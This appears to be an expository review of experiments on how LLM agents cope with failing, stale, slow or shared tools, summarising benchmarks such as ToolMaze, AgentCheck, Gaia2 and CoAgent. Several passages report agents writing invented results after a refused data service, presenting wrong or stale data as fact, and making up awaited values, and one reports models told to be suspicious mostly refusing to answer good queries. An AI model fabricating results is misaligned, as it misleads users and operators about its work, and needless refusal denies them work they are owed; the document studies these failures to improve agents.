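In a small test with a coding agent, the new format also reduced fabrication. Two Qwen models each attempted six tasks in which a data service refused access. With the usual format, they reported the problem in 7 of the 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5. With the new format, they reported it in all 12 runs and invented no results.

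These results support much of the objection, since the same model can recover well or badly depending on the software around it, but the model also matters. Given the same error in the same format, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call 98 percent of the time after a temporary failure, while another model never did. The effect of the new format also varied by model. On coding tasks with temporary faults, Qwen3-32B went from passing half to passing all of them, but Qwen3-8B dropped from three of six to two.

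The execution shortfall of the model and harness together matters most to an operator. Someone comparing models should test each in more than one harness, because a model that recovers well in LangChain may not do so in another.

A harness also can't fix every failure by retrying. A persistent error needs another tool, a different plan or an honest report to the user, and the model usually has to choose among them. Even a temporary error is safe to retry only if the call is idempotent, and Woo's program can't determine whether it is.

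## Experiments with tool results that look right but are wrong

A harness can retry a failed call only if it detects the failure. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to order three desk lamps if they are in stock. The agent calls the inventory tool, which reads from a copy of the shop's database that stopped updating yesterday. The call returns code 200 and a count of 12 lamps, although the last one sold this morning. The harness detects no error and passes the result to the model. The number is plausible and in the right field, so the model tells the customer the lamps are available and places the order. The model would have received the same message if the shop really had 12 lamps, so the result gave no reason to call the tool again, and a second call would also have returned 12.

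A count of −5 would be easier to catch than a wrong count that looks plausible. Most experiments on silent failures use impossible values or similar clues, and agents still miss many of them.

Incomplete results can be just as misleading. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed out that most work on tool use assumed that errors come with an explicit signal.

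### ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze to test whether agents can find another way to finish a task after a tool fails. It has 270 simulated tools, which look up their answers in fixed tables, and 100 tasks at each of four levels. A level 1 task is a single chain of about five calls with no substitute tools. At level 2, at least one step has a substitute tool, such as a second weather service. At level 3, one sequence of tools can replace another. Level 4 tasks combine several of these alternatives and take about 11 calls.

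Each task has one version without a fault and four versions with a fault, for a total of 2,000 test cases. The faults are either visible or silent, and either transient or persistent. For the silent ones, a language model rewrote the tool's normal result to contain an impossible value, data about the wrong city, a total that didn't match its list, or a similar error. If several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck but can always get around it by switching tools.

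To pass after a transient fault, the agent has to repeat the call and finish the task. After a persistent one, it has to switch to a substitute and finish. Level 1 tasks have no substitutes, so the agent passes by stopping and reporting the failure.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two sets of instructions. The standard instructions tell the agent to complete every part of the task. The other set warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, asks the agent to consider whether each result makes sense, and tells it to stop and report if no tool can do a necessary step. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of five models passed, averaged over the four levels.

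| Model | No fault | Visible, transient | Visible, persistent | Silent, transient | Silent, persistent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| with warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| with warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| with warning | 74.8 | 66.3 | 37.0 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
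| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| with warning | 68.0 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| with warning | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Agents received the warning only on tasks with a fault, so the "no fault" figures in the warning rows come from repeat runs with the standard instructions. The experiment can't show whether the warning makes agents perform worse when every tool works.

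Visible transient faults lowered DeepSeek's score by less than 2 points and did not lower Qwen's. Claude's score fell by 28 points, but the warning restored nearly all of them, so that loss came from how the agent was instructed. Silent faults were far more damaging. Without the warning, none of the five models passed more than 12 percent of the tasks with silent faults, and even with it Claude passed only about a quarter.

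Some of the improvement came from learning the rules of the test, since the standard instructions never mention that stopping can be the right choice. On level 1 tasks with a persistent silent fault, where an agent can pass only by stopping, Gemini rose from 5 to 54 percent with the warning. That increase accounts for about half of its overall 25-point gain on persistent silent faults.

Zhu and colleagues also report a perturbation recovery rate, which measures how often agents that met the fault responded correctly by retrying, switching tools or stopping, whether or not they then finished the task. With the warning, the models averaged 81 percent for visible transient faults and 38 percent for visible persistent ones. For silent faults, the rates were about 28 and 18 percent. The average therefore fell from roughly 60 percent for visible faults to 23 percent for silent ones, so agents recovered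 from silent faults well under half as often. The paper gives this as a fall of about 37 percent, but it is 37 percentage points.

Their claim about model size rests on weaker evidence. They fitted a line to six open models and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.85-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.88-point increase in recovery. From the ratio of these gains, they conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with scale than basic task execution. But the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The only two from the same generation, Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3.5 397B, passed 41.5 and 42.0 percent of fault-free tasks and had average recovery rates of 29.5 and 29.6 percent without the warning. Both measures were almost the same despite an elevenfold difference in size, so the fitted line may mostly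 reflect differences between developers.

ToolMaze's harness also had a flaw, which Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) describe in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the conversation, so the model later acted as if they had all run. This could lower scores on tasks with or without a fault. After fixing the flaw, Dip and colleagues gave seven open models a checklist for inspecting tool results. The models passed 56 percent of tasks without a fault, 38 percent with a visible fault and 23 percent with a silent one. Silent faults were still the most harmful, although these models and instructions differed from Zhu's.

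### Noticing that a result is wrong

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar divide. They ran five agents through ten scenarios for each of twelve faults. Four of the faults affect execution (timeouts, server errors, refused permission and changed field names), four affect the quality of the data (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results), and four are security attacks.

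| Agent | Execution faults passed, of 40 | Data-quality faults passed, of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini, in each of two set-ups | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the injector replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. The result includes the year, so an attentive reader could spot the problem. Three of the five agents presented the 2011 figure as current, and the other two gave the newer figure. Automatic retries raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but its passes on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix Mazumder and Lia tried.

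Agents pass these scenarios without completing the task. An agent passes a timeout scenario by admitting that the tool failed, which only requires reading the error message. To pass a stale-data scenario, it has to notice an old date and question the figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and say that readers should treat this finding as a hypothesis.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a fault ended in a confident answer that the agent never obtained. These agents accepted the bad data when they first saw it. This suggests that longer or more sophisticated recovery procedures won't help much, because the agents never start them.

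*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures how often agents report a problem when nothing is wrong, a control that most such experiments lack. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted 24 tasks. In some trials, an injector altered a tool result by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents treated the altered result as a problem in 58.8 percent of trials, but they also treated a correct result as a problem in 26.8 percent of trials. The alterations therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

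Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to check every result helped. Models that reason at length before answering noticed failures 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but the two groups recovered about equally well. Two Claude models noticed 60.6 percent of the silent failures without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it.

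This seems to contradict ToolMaze, where a warning more than quadrupled Claude's success on silent faults. But the errors in ToolMaze were meant to be obvious, and its warning also told agents what to do about them. A general reminder to check results gives an agent no way to recognise a price that is 30 percent too high.

### Diagnosing the fault

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents fail because they can't recover or because they don't know what went wrong. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five hazards. The tool may differ from its documentation, the request may change before it reaches the tool, the tool may crash or time out, its result may come in an unexpected format, or sources may disagree. An automatic check and human reviewers confirmed that each task could still be solved.

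Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best of the twelve models, solving 51.3 percent of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3 percent. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the hazards than with working tools. Tian and colleagues then gave the models a second chance on the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, whereas a brief explanation of the fault raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points and recovered 60 to 80 percent of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 53.5 percent with the extra rounds and 77.5 percent with the explanation.

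Most of the failures were therefore avoidable, given the right information. But the experimenters knew which answers were wrong and why. An operator whose agent has just quoted an outdated fare usually knows neither, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a better harness would achieve.

ToolBench-X also provides some evidence that silent faults are not always worse than visible ones. The models averaged 33 percent on tasks with crashes and timeouts, which are mostly visible, and 58 percent on tasks with unexpected formats, which often produce no error. An oddly formatted result still contains the right value, though, so it is less harmful than a wrong one. The hazards also occurred in different tasks, some of which may have been harder even without the hazards.

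### Attaching a notice to a suspicious result

A harness can check results itself and tell the agent when one looks wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built such a system in *Outcome Monitors*. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, a program examines fault-free runs and records properties that always held, such as "this price is positive" or "this date is never later than that one".
2. During a task, it checks each tool result against the properties recorded for that tool.
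3. If a property is violated, it leaves the result in place and attaches a notice that names the property and lists tools the agent could use instead, including the same tool again.

The agent can ignore the notice. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the system on 80 of ToolMaze's level 3 and 4 tasks with silent faults, using properties learned from other tasks. Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, notices raised the number of successful runs from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9 to 28.1 percent). In 62 matched pairs, only the run with notices succeeded, while in 7 pairs only the run without them did. Even with notices, 230 runs failed.

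Most of the benefit came from the list of tools. In a separate test, notices without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Naming the violated property instead of giving a general caution made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. A ToolMaze agent often has a working substitute and may only need a prompt to use it. The same notice would be less useful where only one tool has the data.

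The monitors also miss errors that don't violate a learned property. To test this, Panthi and Abdelfattah took eight kinds of fault from incidents in Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a personal assistant in daily use. The person who designed the faults didn't know which properties the monitors could check. The monitors flagged about 46 percent of these faults. They caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about a number or another structured value, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text.

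### Errors that nothing in the result reveals

ToolMaze's instructions for creating silent faults require them to be detectable with common sense or basic logic. This makes the test fair to agents but leaves out failures like the stale lamp count. A careful person might still miss some of ToolMaze's faults. For example, an agent that asks for the weather in Beijing and receives Tokyo's can easily spot the mistake if the result names the city, but not if it contains only a temperature.

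Dip and colleagues studied errors that a reader can't detect from the result alone. Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, and the catalogue sometimes ignored a condition, joined the conditions with "or" instead of "and", or otherwise returned a plausible wrong total. Without a safeguard, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulty runs. Adding Outcome Monitors lowered this only to 72.2 percent, because a wrong count usually has all the properties of a right one.

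Extra queries can expose many of these errors. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. If it ignores the quality filter, it reports 120 samples that passed and 120 that didn't. Together these should equal the number of tumour samples, but they add up to 240. In general, for conditions $A$ and $B$, a working catalogue must satisfy

$$N(A\text{ and }B)+N(A\text{ and not }B)=N(A),$$

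where $N$ is the number of matching records. This holds only if every record either meets condition $B$ or doesn't, so missing values can break it. A fault that distorts all three counts consistently will also pass.

Telling the agents only that a count had failed this check left 70.1 percent of answers wrong, because most agents reported the number anyway. When the instructions also let them answer that the count could not be determined, 18.2 percent of answers were wrong, though this ranged from 0 to 59 percent depending on the model. When the harness withheld the suspicious count, 1.7 percent of answers were wrong.

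This fix doesn't reduce the execution shortfall. Correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent of faulty runs, because the agents now mostly said they couldn't determine the count. A benchmark that scores only successes would give the safer system a slightly lower score, so evaluators who test silent failures should count wrong answers and honest refusals separately.

### The cost of suspicion

An agent that doubts its tools will catch more errors, but it will also spend time checking good results and may reject some of them. Dip and colleagues give an example with three versions of GPT-5.6, which is newer than any model tested on ToolMaze. Without safeguards, these models gave wrong counts in 59 to 89 percent of faulty runs. When told to carry out the consistency check themselves, they gave few wrong answers (4.5 percent), but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent.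 Dip and colleagues suggest that the models mostly refused to answer. When the harness carried out the check instead, fault-free accuracy was 98.1 percent. The drop in accuracy therefore came from asking the models to be suspicious, and precise checks in ordinary code avoided it.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tool results are silently wrong. At the rates in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents would flag 59 of the wrong results and about 2,650 of the good ones, so only about 2 percent of their flags would be correct. In an audit on ToolMaze, the Outcome Monitors flagged 79.6 percent of silent faults and 1.39 percent of good results. At those rates, they would flag 80 of the wrong results and 138 of the good ones, so more than a third of their flags would be correct.

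Even these false alarms can change what an agent does. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents completed 74 tasks with the monitors and 74 without, but five tasks succeeded only with the monitors and five only without. Their best estimates favour using the monitors at any fault rate, but on their most pessimistic assumptions the benefits exceed the harm only if at least about a third of tasks contain a fault.

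The notices added 7 percent to the cost of running the agent. Having a second model review each call before it ran added 498 percent and helped less.

If a harness sends every call twice and uses the second result, the agent doesn't need to suspect that the first was wrong. Dip and colleagues' agents passed 60.4 percent of ToolMaze tasks with transient silent faults this way, so a simple harness can remove most of the loss from these faults. But the method doesn't help when the second call returns the same stale data, and in a test on ToolMaze it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

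### From injected errors to real use

Claude's score on ToolMaze fell by about 71 points in a test where every task had a silent fault. If 1 percent of a deployed agent's tasks had such a fault, and those tasks were otherwise typical, the same behaviour would lower its success rate by about 0.7 points, or by about 7 points if 10 percent had one.

The harm also varies widely between faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah put the incident-based faults into the same 80 ToolMaze tasks, without the notices. Two DeepSeek models passed 65.0 and 67.5 percent of them, compared with 16 and 18 percent when the tasks had ToolMaze's own silent faults. Grading probably explains some of the difference, because ToolMaze requires a recovery step after its own faults, whereas a run with an incident-based fault could pass even if the agent used the corrupted value. In cases that Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace,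 agents carried the wrong value forward about one time in five, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that silent faults had almost no effect on what agents did. After a silent fault, 60.4 percent of runs reached the same final state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3 percent rate at which two fault-free runs matched. But the comparison covered only the state of the simulated systems. An agent that reads a wrong fare and quotes it to a customer changes nothing in the database, so this measure would miss the error.

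Evidence on how often silent failures occur is indirect. In the GitHub reports behind MCP-Injector, wrong or malformed content made up 19 percent of failures, but people can't report errors they never notice. Wu found that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70 percent of its silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitors on 53,078 recorded responses from public tools and flagged 0.80 percent. Some flags may be false alarms, and the monitors would have missed most errors in plausible text.

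Dip and colleagues sent deliberately mistaken requests to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one with a plausible but wrong or incomplete result. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. These tests show that silent failures are easy to trigger, but not that they happen often. On nine of these services, open models using documentation with one wrong filter name gave wrong answers 89.8 percent of the time. With correct documentation, they were right 92.1 percent of the time.

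An operator could get a better estimate by randomly sampling the results its agents received and comparing each with an authoritative source. A shop, for example, could check the reported stock against its shelves. It would have to do so soon after the call, because stock can change within hours.

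## Experiments on slow tools and shared resources

A tool result can become outdated before the agent acts on it. For example, a shop's last lamp may sell while the agent is writing to the customer, and slow tools or a slow model make this more likely. Slowness can also make an agent miss a deadline or exceed a step's time limit, in which case the harness cuts the step off. Several groups have tested agents in simulated worlds that keep changing while the agent thinks. Others have let agents share files or machines and measured how often they spoiled each other's work.

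### The chance of meeting a slow call

If 1 percent of calls are slow, and slow calls are independent of each other, a task of 20 calls meets at least one with probability

$$1-0.99^{20}=0.18.$$

For a task of 100 calls, the figure is 63 percent.

The average time per task doesn't show how many tasks run too long. Suppose each call has a 1 percent chance of taking 30 seconds and otherwise takes 1 second. A task with 20 calls then takes 25.8 seconds on average, well under the 45 seconds that customers will wait. But 18 percent of tasks include at least one slow call and take 49 seconds or more, so those customers give up. An operator therefore learns more from the slowest few percent of tasks than from the average.

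Sending all 20 calls at once shortens most tasks to 1 second, but 18 percent of tasks still take 30 seconds. A harness could send a second copy of any search that has taken more than 2 seconds and use whichever answer comes first. If slow calls are independent, both copies will be slow only once in 10,000 calls. But if the calls are slow because the server is overloaded, the extra copies add to the load and make the delays worse. As with failures, slow calls that come in clusters affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

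### Gaia2 and a clock that keeps running

In most simulated benchmarks, the environment does not change while the model generates text. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), every second the model spends generating text moves the simulated clock forward, and messages can arrive in the meantime. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, built on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). According to *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform, time passes in all the scenarios, including those without a deadline.

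In one time-sensitive scenario, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. A checker compares each action that changes something to a reference solution, and rejects actions outside a permitted time window. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each passed.

| Model | Long sequences of actions | Time-sensitive tasks |
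|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 |

Additional reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's success rate on tasks requiring long sequences of actions, but reduced it to zero on time-sensitive tasks. Froger and colleagues then reran the time-sensitive tasks without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5's success rate with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4 percent, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4's, which rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent.

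The experiment changed the speed of the model and left the tools alone, so it shows how much delay can hurt performance when there are deadlines, but not how much delay real tools add. Even with thinking time removed, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so speed was far from its only problem. Froger and colleagues also adjusted the clock to exclude outages and rate limits at the companies running the models, which would have slowed a deployed agent further. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well balance speed and accuracy differently.

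Gaia2 also has a noise condition, which adds random tool failures, changes to the way tools must be called, and distractions such as spam emails. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 35.4 percent of these tasks, and most models passed fewer than 20 percent. We can't tell from these scores how much the noise lowered performance, because the noise tasks are altered versions of a 160-task subset and the main results don't include noise-free scores for that subset. The mix of tasks matters a lot, since GPT-5's scores on the other categories ranged from 0 to 79.6 percent. Even with a matching baseline, the condition couldn't separate the effect of tool failures from the effect of distractions, because it combines them.

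### Games that don't wait for the agent

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied how quickly the agents' environment changed. The agents played three simple video games, including Snake. The game advanced whenever the model had generated a set number of tokens (short pieces of text), whether or not it had chosen a move. If it hadn't, the game made a default move, such as continuing straight ahead.

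An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. At 50 tokens a second, these intervals would be about 11 minutes and 80 seconds, so the agent would do badly even with more than a minute between changes. In one game of Snake, it planned from a position the snake had already left, then followed the plan into a wall.

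Cutting the planning short didn't solve this. When Wen and colleagues stopped the same model's reasoning in time for each move, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that doesn't reason at length. The interrupted reasoning usually produced no move. A better design ran two models side by side. One planned at length, while the other chose each move using the latest position and whatever the planner had written so far. This design's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the game sped up.

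Part of the loss comes from how models are trained. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and Frogger. After training on games that paused while it thought, the model lost at least 97 percent of its reward as the interval between game steps shrank from 400 tokens to 50. Training on games that didn't pause, with two further changes, limited the loss to 18 percent on familiar tasks and 31 percent on a new one. The table shows what each change added in Snake.

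| Training | Reward, one step per 200 tokens | Reward, one step per 50 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| The game pauses for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The model also sees new positions while thinking | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| The game also speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Letting the model see new positions while it was still thinking removed most of the remaining loss at the slower speed, but helped little at the faster one, where it had less time to use them. Many tool-using agents still receive new information, such as a customer's reply or a price change, only after they finish a step. These results suggest that better training and a better harness could remove much of the harm from stale information. They may not carry over to real tasks, though, because Snake has only four moves with immediate consequences, and an agent that books travel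 can't practise the same booking thousands of times against real airlines.

### Tools that answer later

The experiments above slow down the model, whereas *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) delays the tools. Each agent was given two or three unrelated tasks at once. After most calls, the agent learned only that the result wasn't ready, and it could work on another task while it waited.

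GPT-4.1 came first among 19 models, completing every task in 38 percent of its sets. Weaker models often continued with the same task before the result arrived, and sometimes made up the values they were waiting for. Other models left out one of the tasks or used a tool that belonged to another task.

The low scores exaggerate the effect of delay, because a set counts as a success only if the agent completes every task in it. GPT-4.1 completed 67 percent of the individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would have completed 45 percent of the pairs and 30 percent of the triples, which is consistent with its overall score. Shi and colleagues still found that models scored lower when results were delayed, though the size of the drop varied widely. A harness that makes the agent wait for each result would prevent it from guessing early. The agent would be idle while it waited, but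 this matters only if something else depends on how much time passes.

Delays can also compound in multi-agent systems. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, and the median increase was 14 seconds. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through later steps.

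Chance is a more likely explanation for most of it. A one-second pause doesn't change anything the models read, so it gives them no reason to hold longer conversations, but ChatDev's conversations vary in length anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They added 15 seconds to messages between agents, and the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower because the agents' other work varied. Seyedghorban's team recorded running time, and Zhang's tested whether a language model could diagnose the fault from a log, but neither measured how many tasks succeeded.

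### Running out of time

An agent that would finish a task correctly with more time fails if it reaches the time limit, so the choice of limit partly determines the score. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands on a computer, allows eight hours for every task. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still occasionally does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

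A generous time limit is sensible for comparing what models can do, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to success with customers who will wait only two minutes. An operator with such customers should apply a two-minute limit and count later successes as failures. Giving the agent the deadline might help it plan. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit, but there is no comparison group, so it is unclear from the results whether agents use the information.

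### Two agents and one seat

Stale information is a particular problem when several agents can change the same data. For example, two agents might each try to book the last seat on one of Mia Li's evening flights for a different customer, using a tool that records whatever seat count the agent calculates.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Seats on record |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 0 seconds | Reads that 1 seat is left | | 1 |
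| 20 seconds | | Reads that 1 seat is left | 1 |
| 60 seconds | Books it and writes 0 | | 0 |
| 75 seconds | | Books it and writes 0 | 0 |

Both customers receive a confirmation for the same seat. Agent B calculated the new count, 0, from the old value of 1, so its write replaced agent A's as if A had never booked, an error called a lost update. If both bookings had been counted, the count would have dropped to −1, which would at least have exposed the mistake.

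A lock prevents conflicts between agents by reserving a record for one agent at a time. If agent A locks a seat when it first reads the seat's record, agent B has to wait until A has finished. This is safe but slow. A's customer may spend ten minutes deciding and then choose another flight, so the lock needs to expire.

A version check lets both agents proceed and catches the conflict when they try to book. Each record has a version number that increases with every change. Both agents read version 7, and each submits its booking on the condition that the record is still at version 7. Agent A's booking succeeds and changes the number to 8, so the system rejects agent B's booking. The seat isn't sold twice, and agent B can see that its booking failed and offer its customer another flight.

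Agents run into such conflicts more often than ordinary programs because they take longer between reading and writing. Suppose someone buys the last seat on a flight like this every 30 minutes on average, at random times. A program that books one second after reading would find the seat gone about 0.06 percent of the time. An agent that takes three minutes would find it gone 9.5 percent of the time ($1-e^{-3/30}$).

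Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about teams of agents. A model may think for minutes about something it read, while the tool calls that could make that information outdated take milliseconds. In their example, one agent writes code that calls a function named `f_A` while another renames the function, so the program doesn't run even though each agent did its own job correctly.

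### Locks and version checks with real agents

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well these methods work, using five office tasks and five server-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. None of the original tasks could interfere with each other, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a conflicting second task for each. Two agents then worked at the same time. A trial counted as correct if the result matched what the agents would have produced by taking turns, in either order.

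In one pair, agent A has to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and agent B has to make a test copy of one service with whatever version it is running. Agent A lists the faulty services before the copy exists, and agent B copies the service before agent A repairs it. Both agents report success, but the copy still has the faulty version and will later serve real customers. If one agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the repaired version, whichever went first.

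Lyu and colleagues ran each pair ten times with each method.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | About 5% less often correct than taking turns |

A deadlock occurs when each agent is waiting for the other to release a lock. Deadlocks happened often because the agents began by reading widely, and each then tried to change something the other had read. The system had to stop one agent, undo its work and restart it. Version checks avoided the waiting but discarded a whole run after a conflict, and used 1.83 times as many tokens as having the agents take turns.

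CoAgent, the method Lyu and colleagues propose, notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. In the example, agent B was notified that the service had a new version and updated the copy with one call. Before every tool runs, it saves the information needed to undo its action, so the harness can also reverse actions made in the wrong order. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent delays them until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

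The 13 percent figure applies to tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict. If 2 percent of a company's tasks conflicted this badly, uncoordinated agents would spoil about 1.7 percent of all tasks. Neither *CoAgent* nor *S-Bus* (2026) measures how often conflicts occur in practice. In *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to the same record and silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials, which was almost guaranteed because the system kept only the last write.

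Lyu and colleagues also say that a stronger model wouldn't have acted differently in the example, because each step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong, because agent A's final check listed the new copy and agent A decided it wasn't part of the job. A more careful agent might have looked at the copy's version, though relying on that would be unwise.

### Interference and poor coordination

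A team of agents may do worse than a single agent because its members misunderstood each other or divided the work badly. In those cases, the team would have failed even if each agent had its own copy of every file.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this almost in isolation by giving two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and a merge tool combined their changes at the end. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

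Neither agent could overwrite the other's files while working, so live interference can't explain the gap. Exchanging messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't help the agents succeed. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and found that the most common cause, in 42 percent of them, was an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing.

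On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is likely simply because larger teams have more to get right. If each added agent brought one more feature and features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests poor coordination, though 46 tasks from three programs are a small sample.

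*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) comes closer to measuring interference itself. A manager agent divided a large programming job among several other agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, they shared a folder and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each had a private copy and merged its work after testing it.

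| Set-up | Score on reproducing research papers | Score on writing software libraries |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Team with a shared folder | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Team with private copies | 63.3 | 59.1 |

Private copies raised the team's score by 7.8 points on the research papers and 3.0 points on the libraries. These gains are the best available estimate of how much sharing a folder lowers the score, but private copies also came with an explicit merging step, which may have caught other mistakes. Chance may also affect the scores. In two runs on the same library with private copies, the team passed 8.7 and 34.3 percent of the tests, mainly because the manager left a crucial file unassigned in the first run.

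The teams weren't faster than a single agent. With private copies, they took 15 percent longer and cost about twice as much on the papers, and they took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much on the libraries. An operator who cared only about cost might sensibly use one agent and avoid the problem.

These experiments undercut Yang and colleagues' claim that stale reads and inconsistent data cause inter-agent misalignment, a category that made up 36.9 percent of failures in one analysis. Some of those failures probably do have that cause, but the agents in CooperBench misunderstood each other without sharing any files, so locks and version checks wouldn't have prevented the misunderstandings.

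### When the benchmark's own machine is too small

Coding benchmarks run real programs on real machines, so they have some friction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers ran the same model, harness and tasks with six levels of resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit.

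| Resources | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors |
|---|---:|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors by 3.7 points, but the success rate showed no clear change. Anthropic's engineers found that most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit had been heading for a wrong answer anyway. The multiplication formula would have misjudged how much these crashes lowered the success rate, because it assumes that tool failures are equally likely on tasks the agent would otherwise pass and on tasks it would fail.

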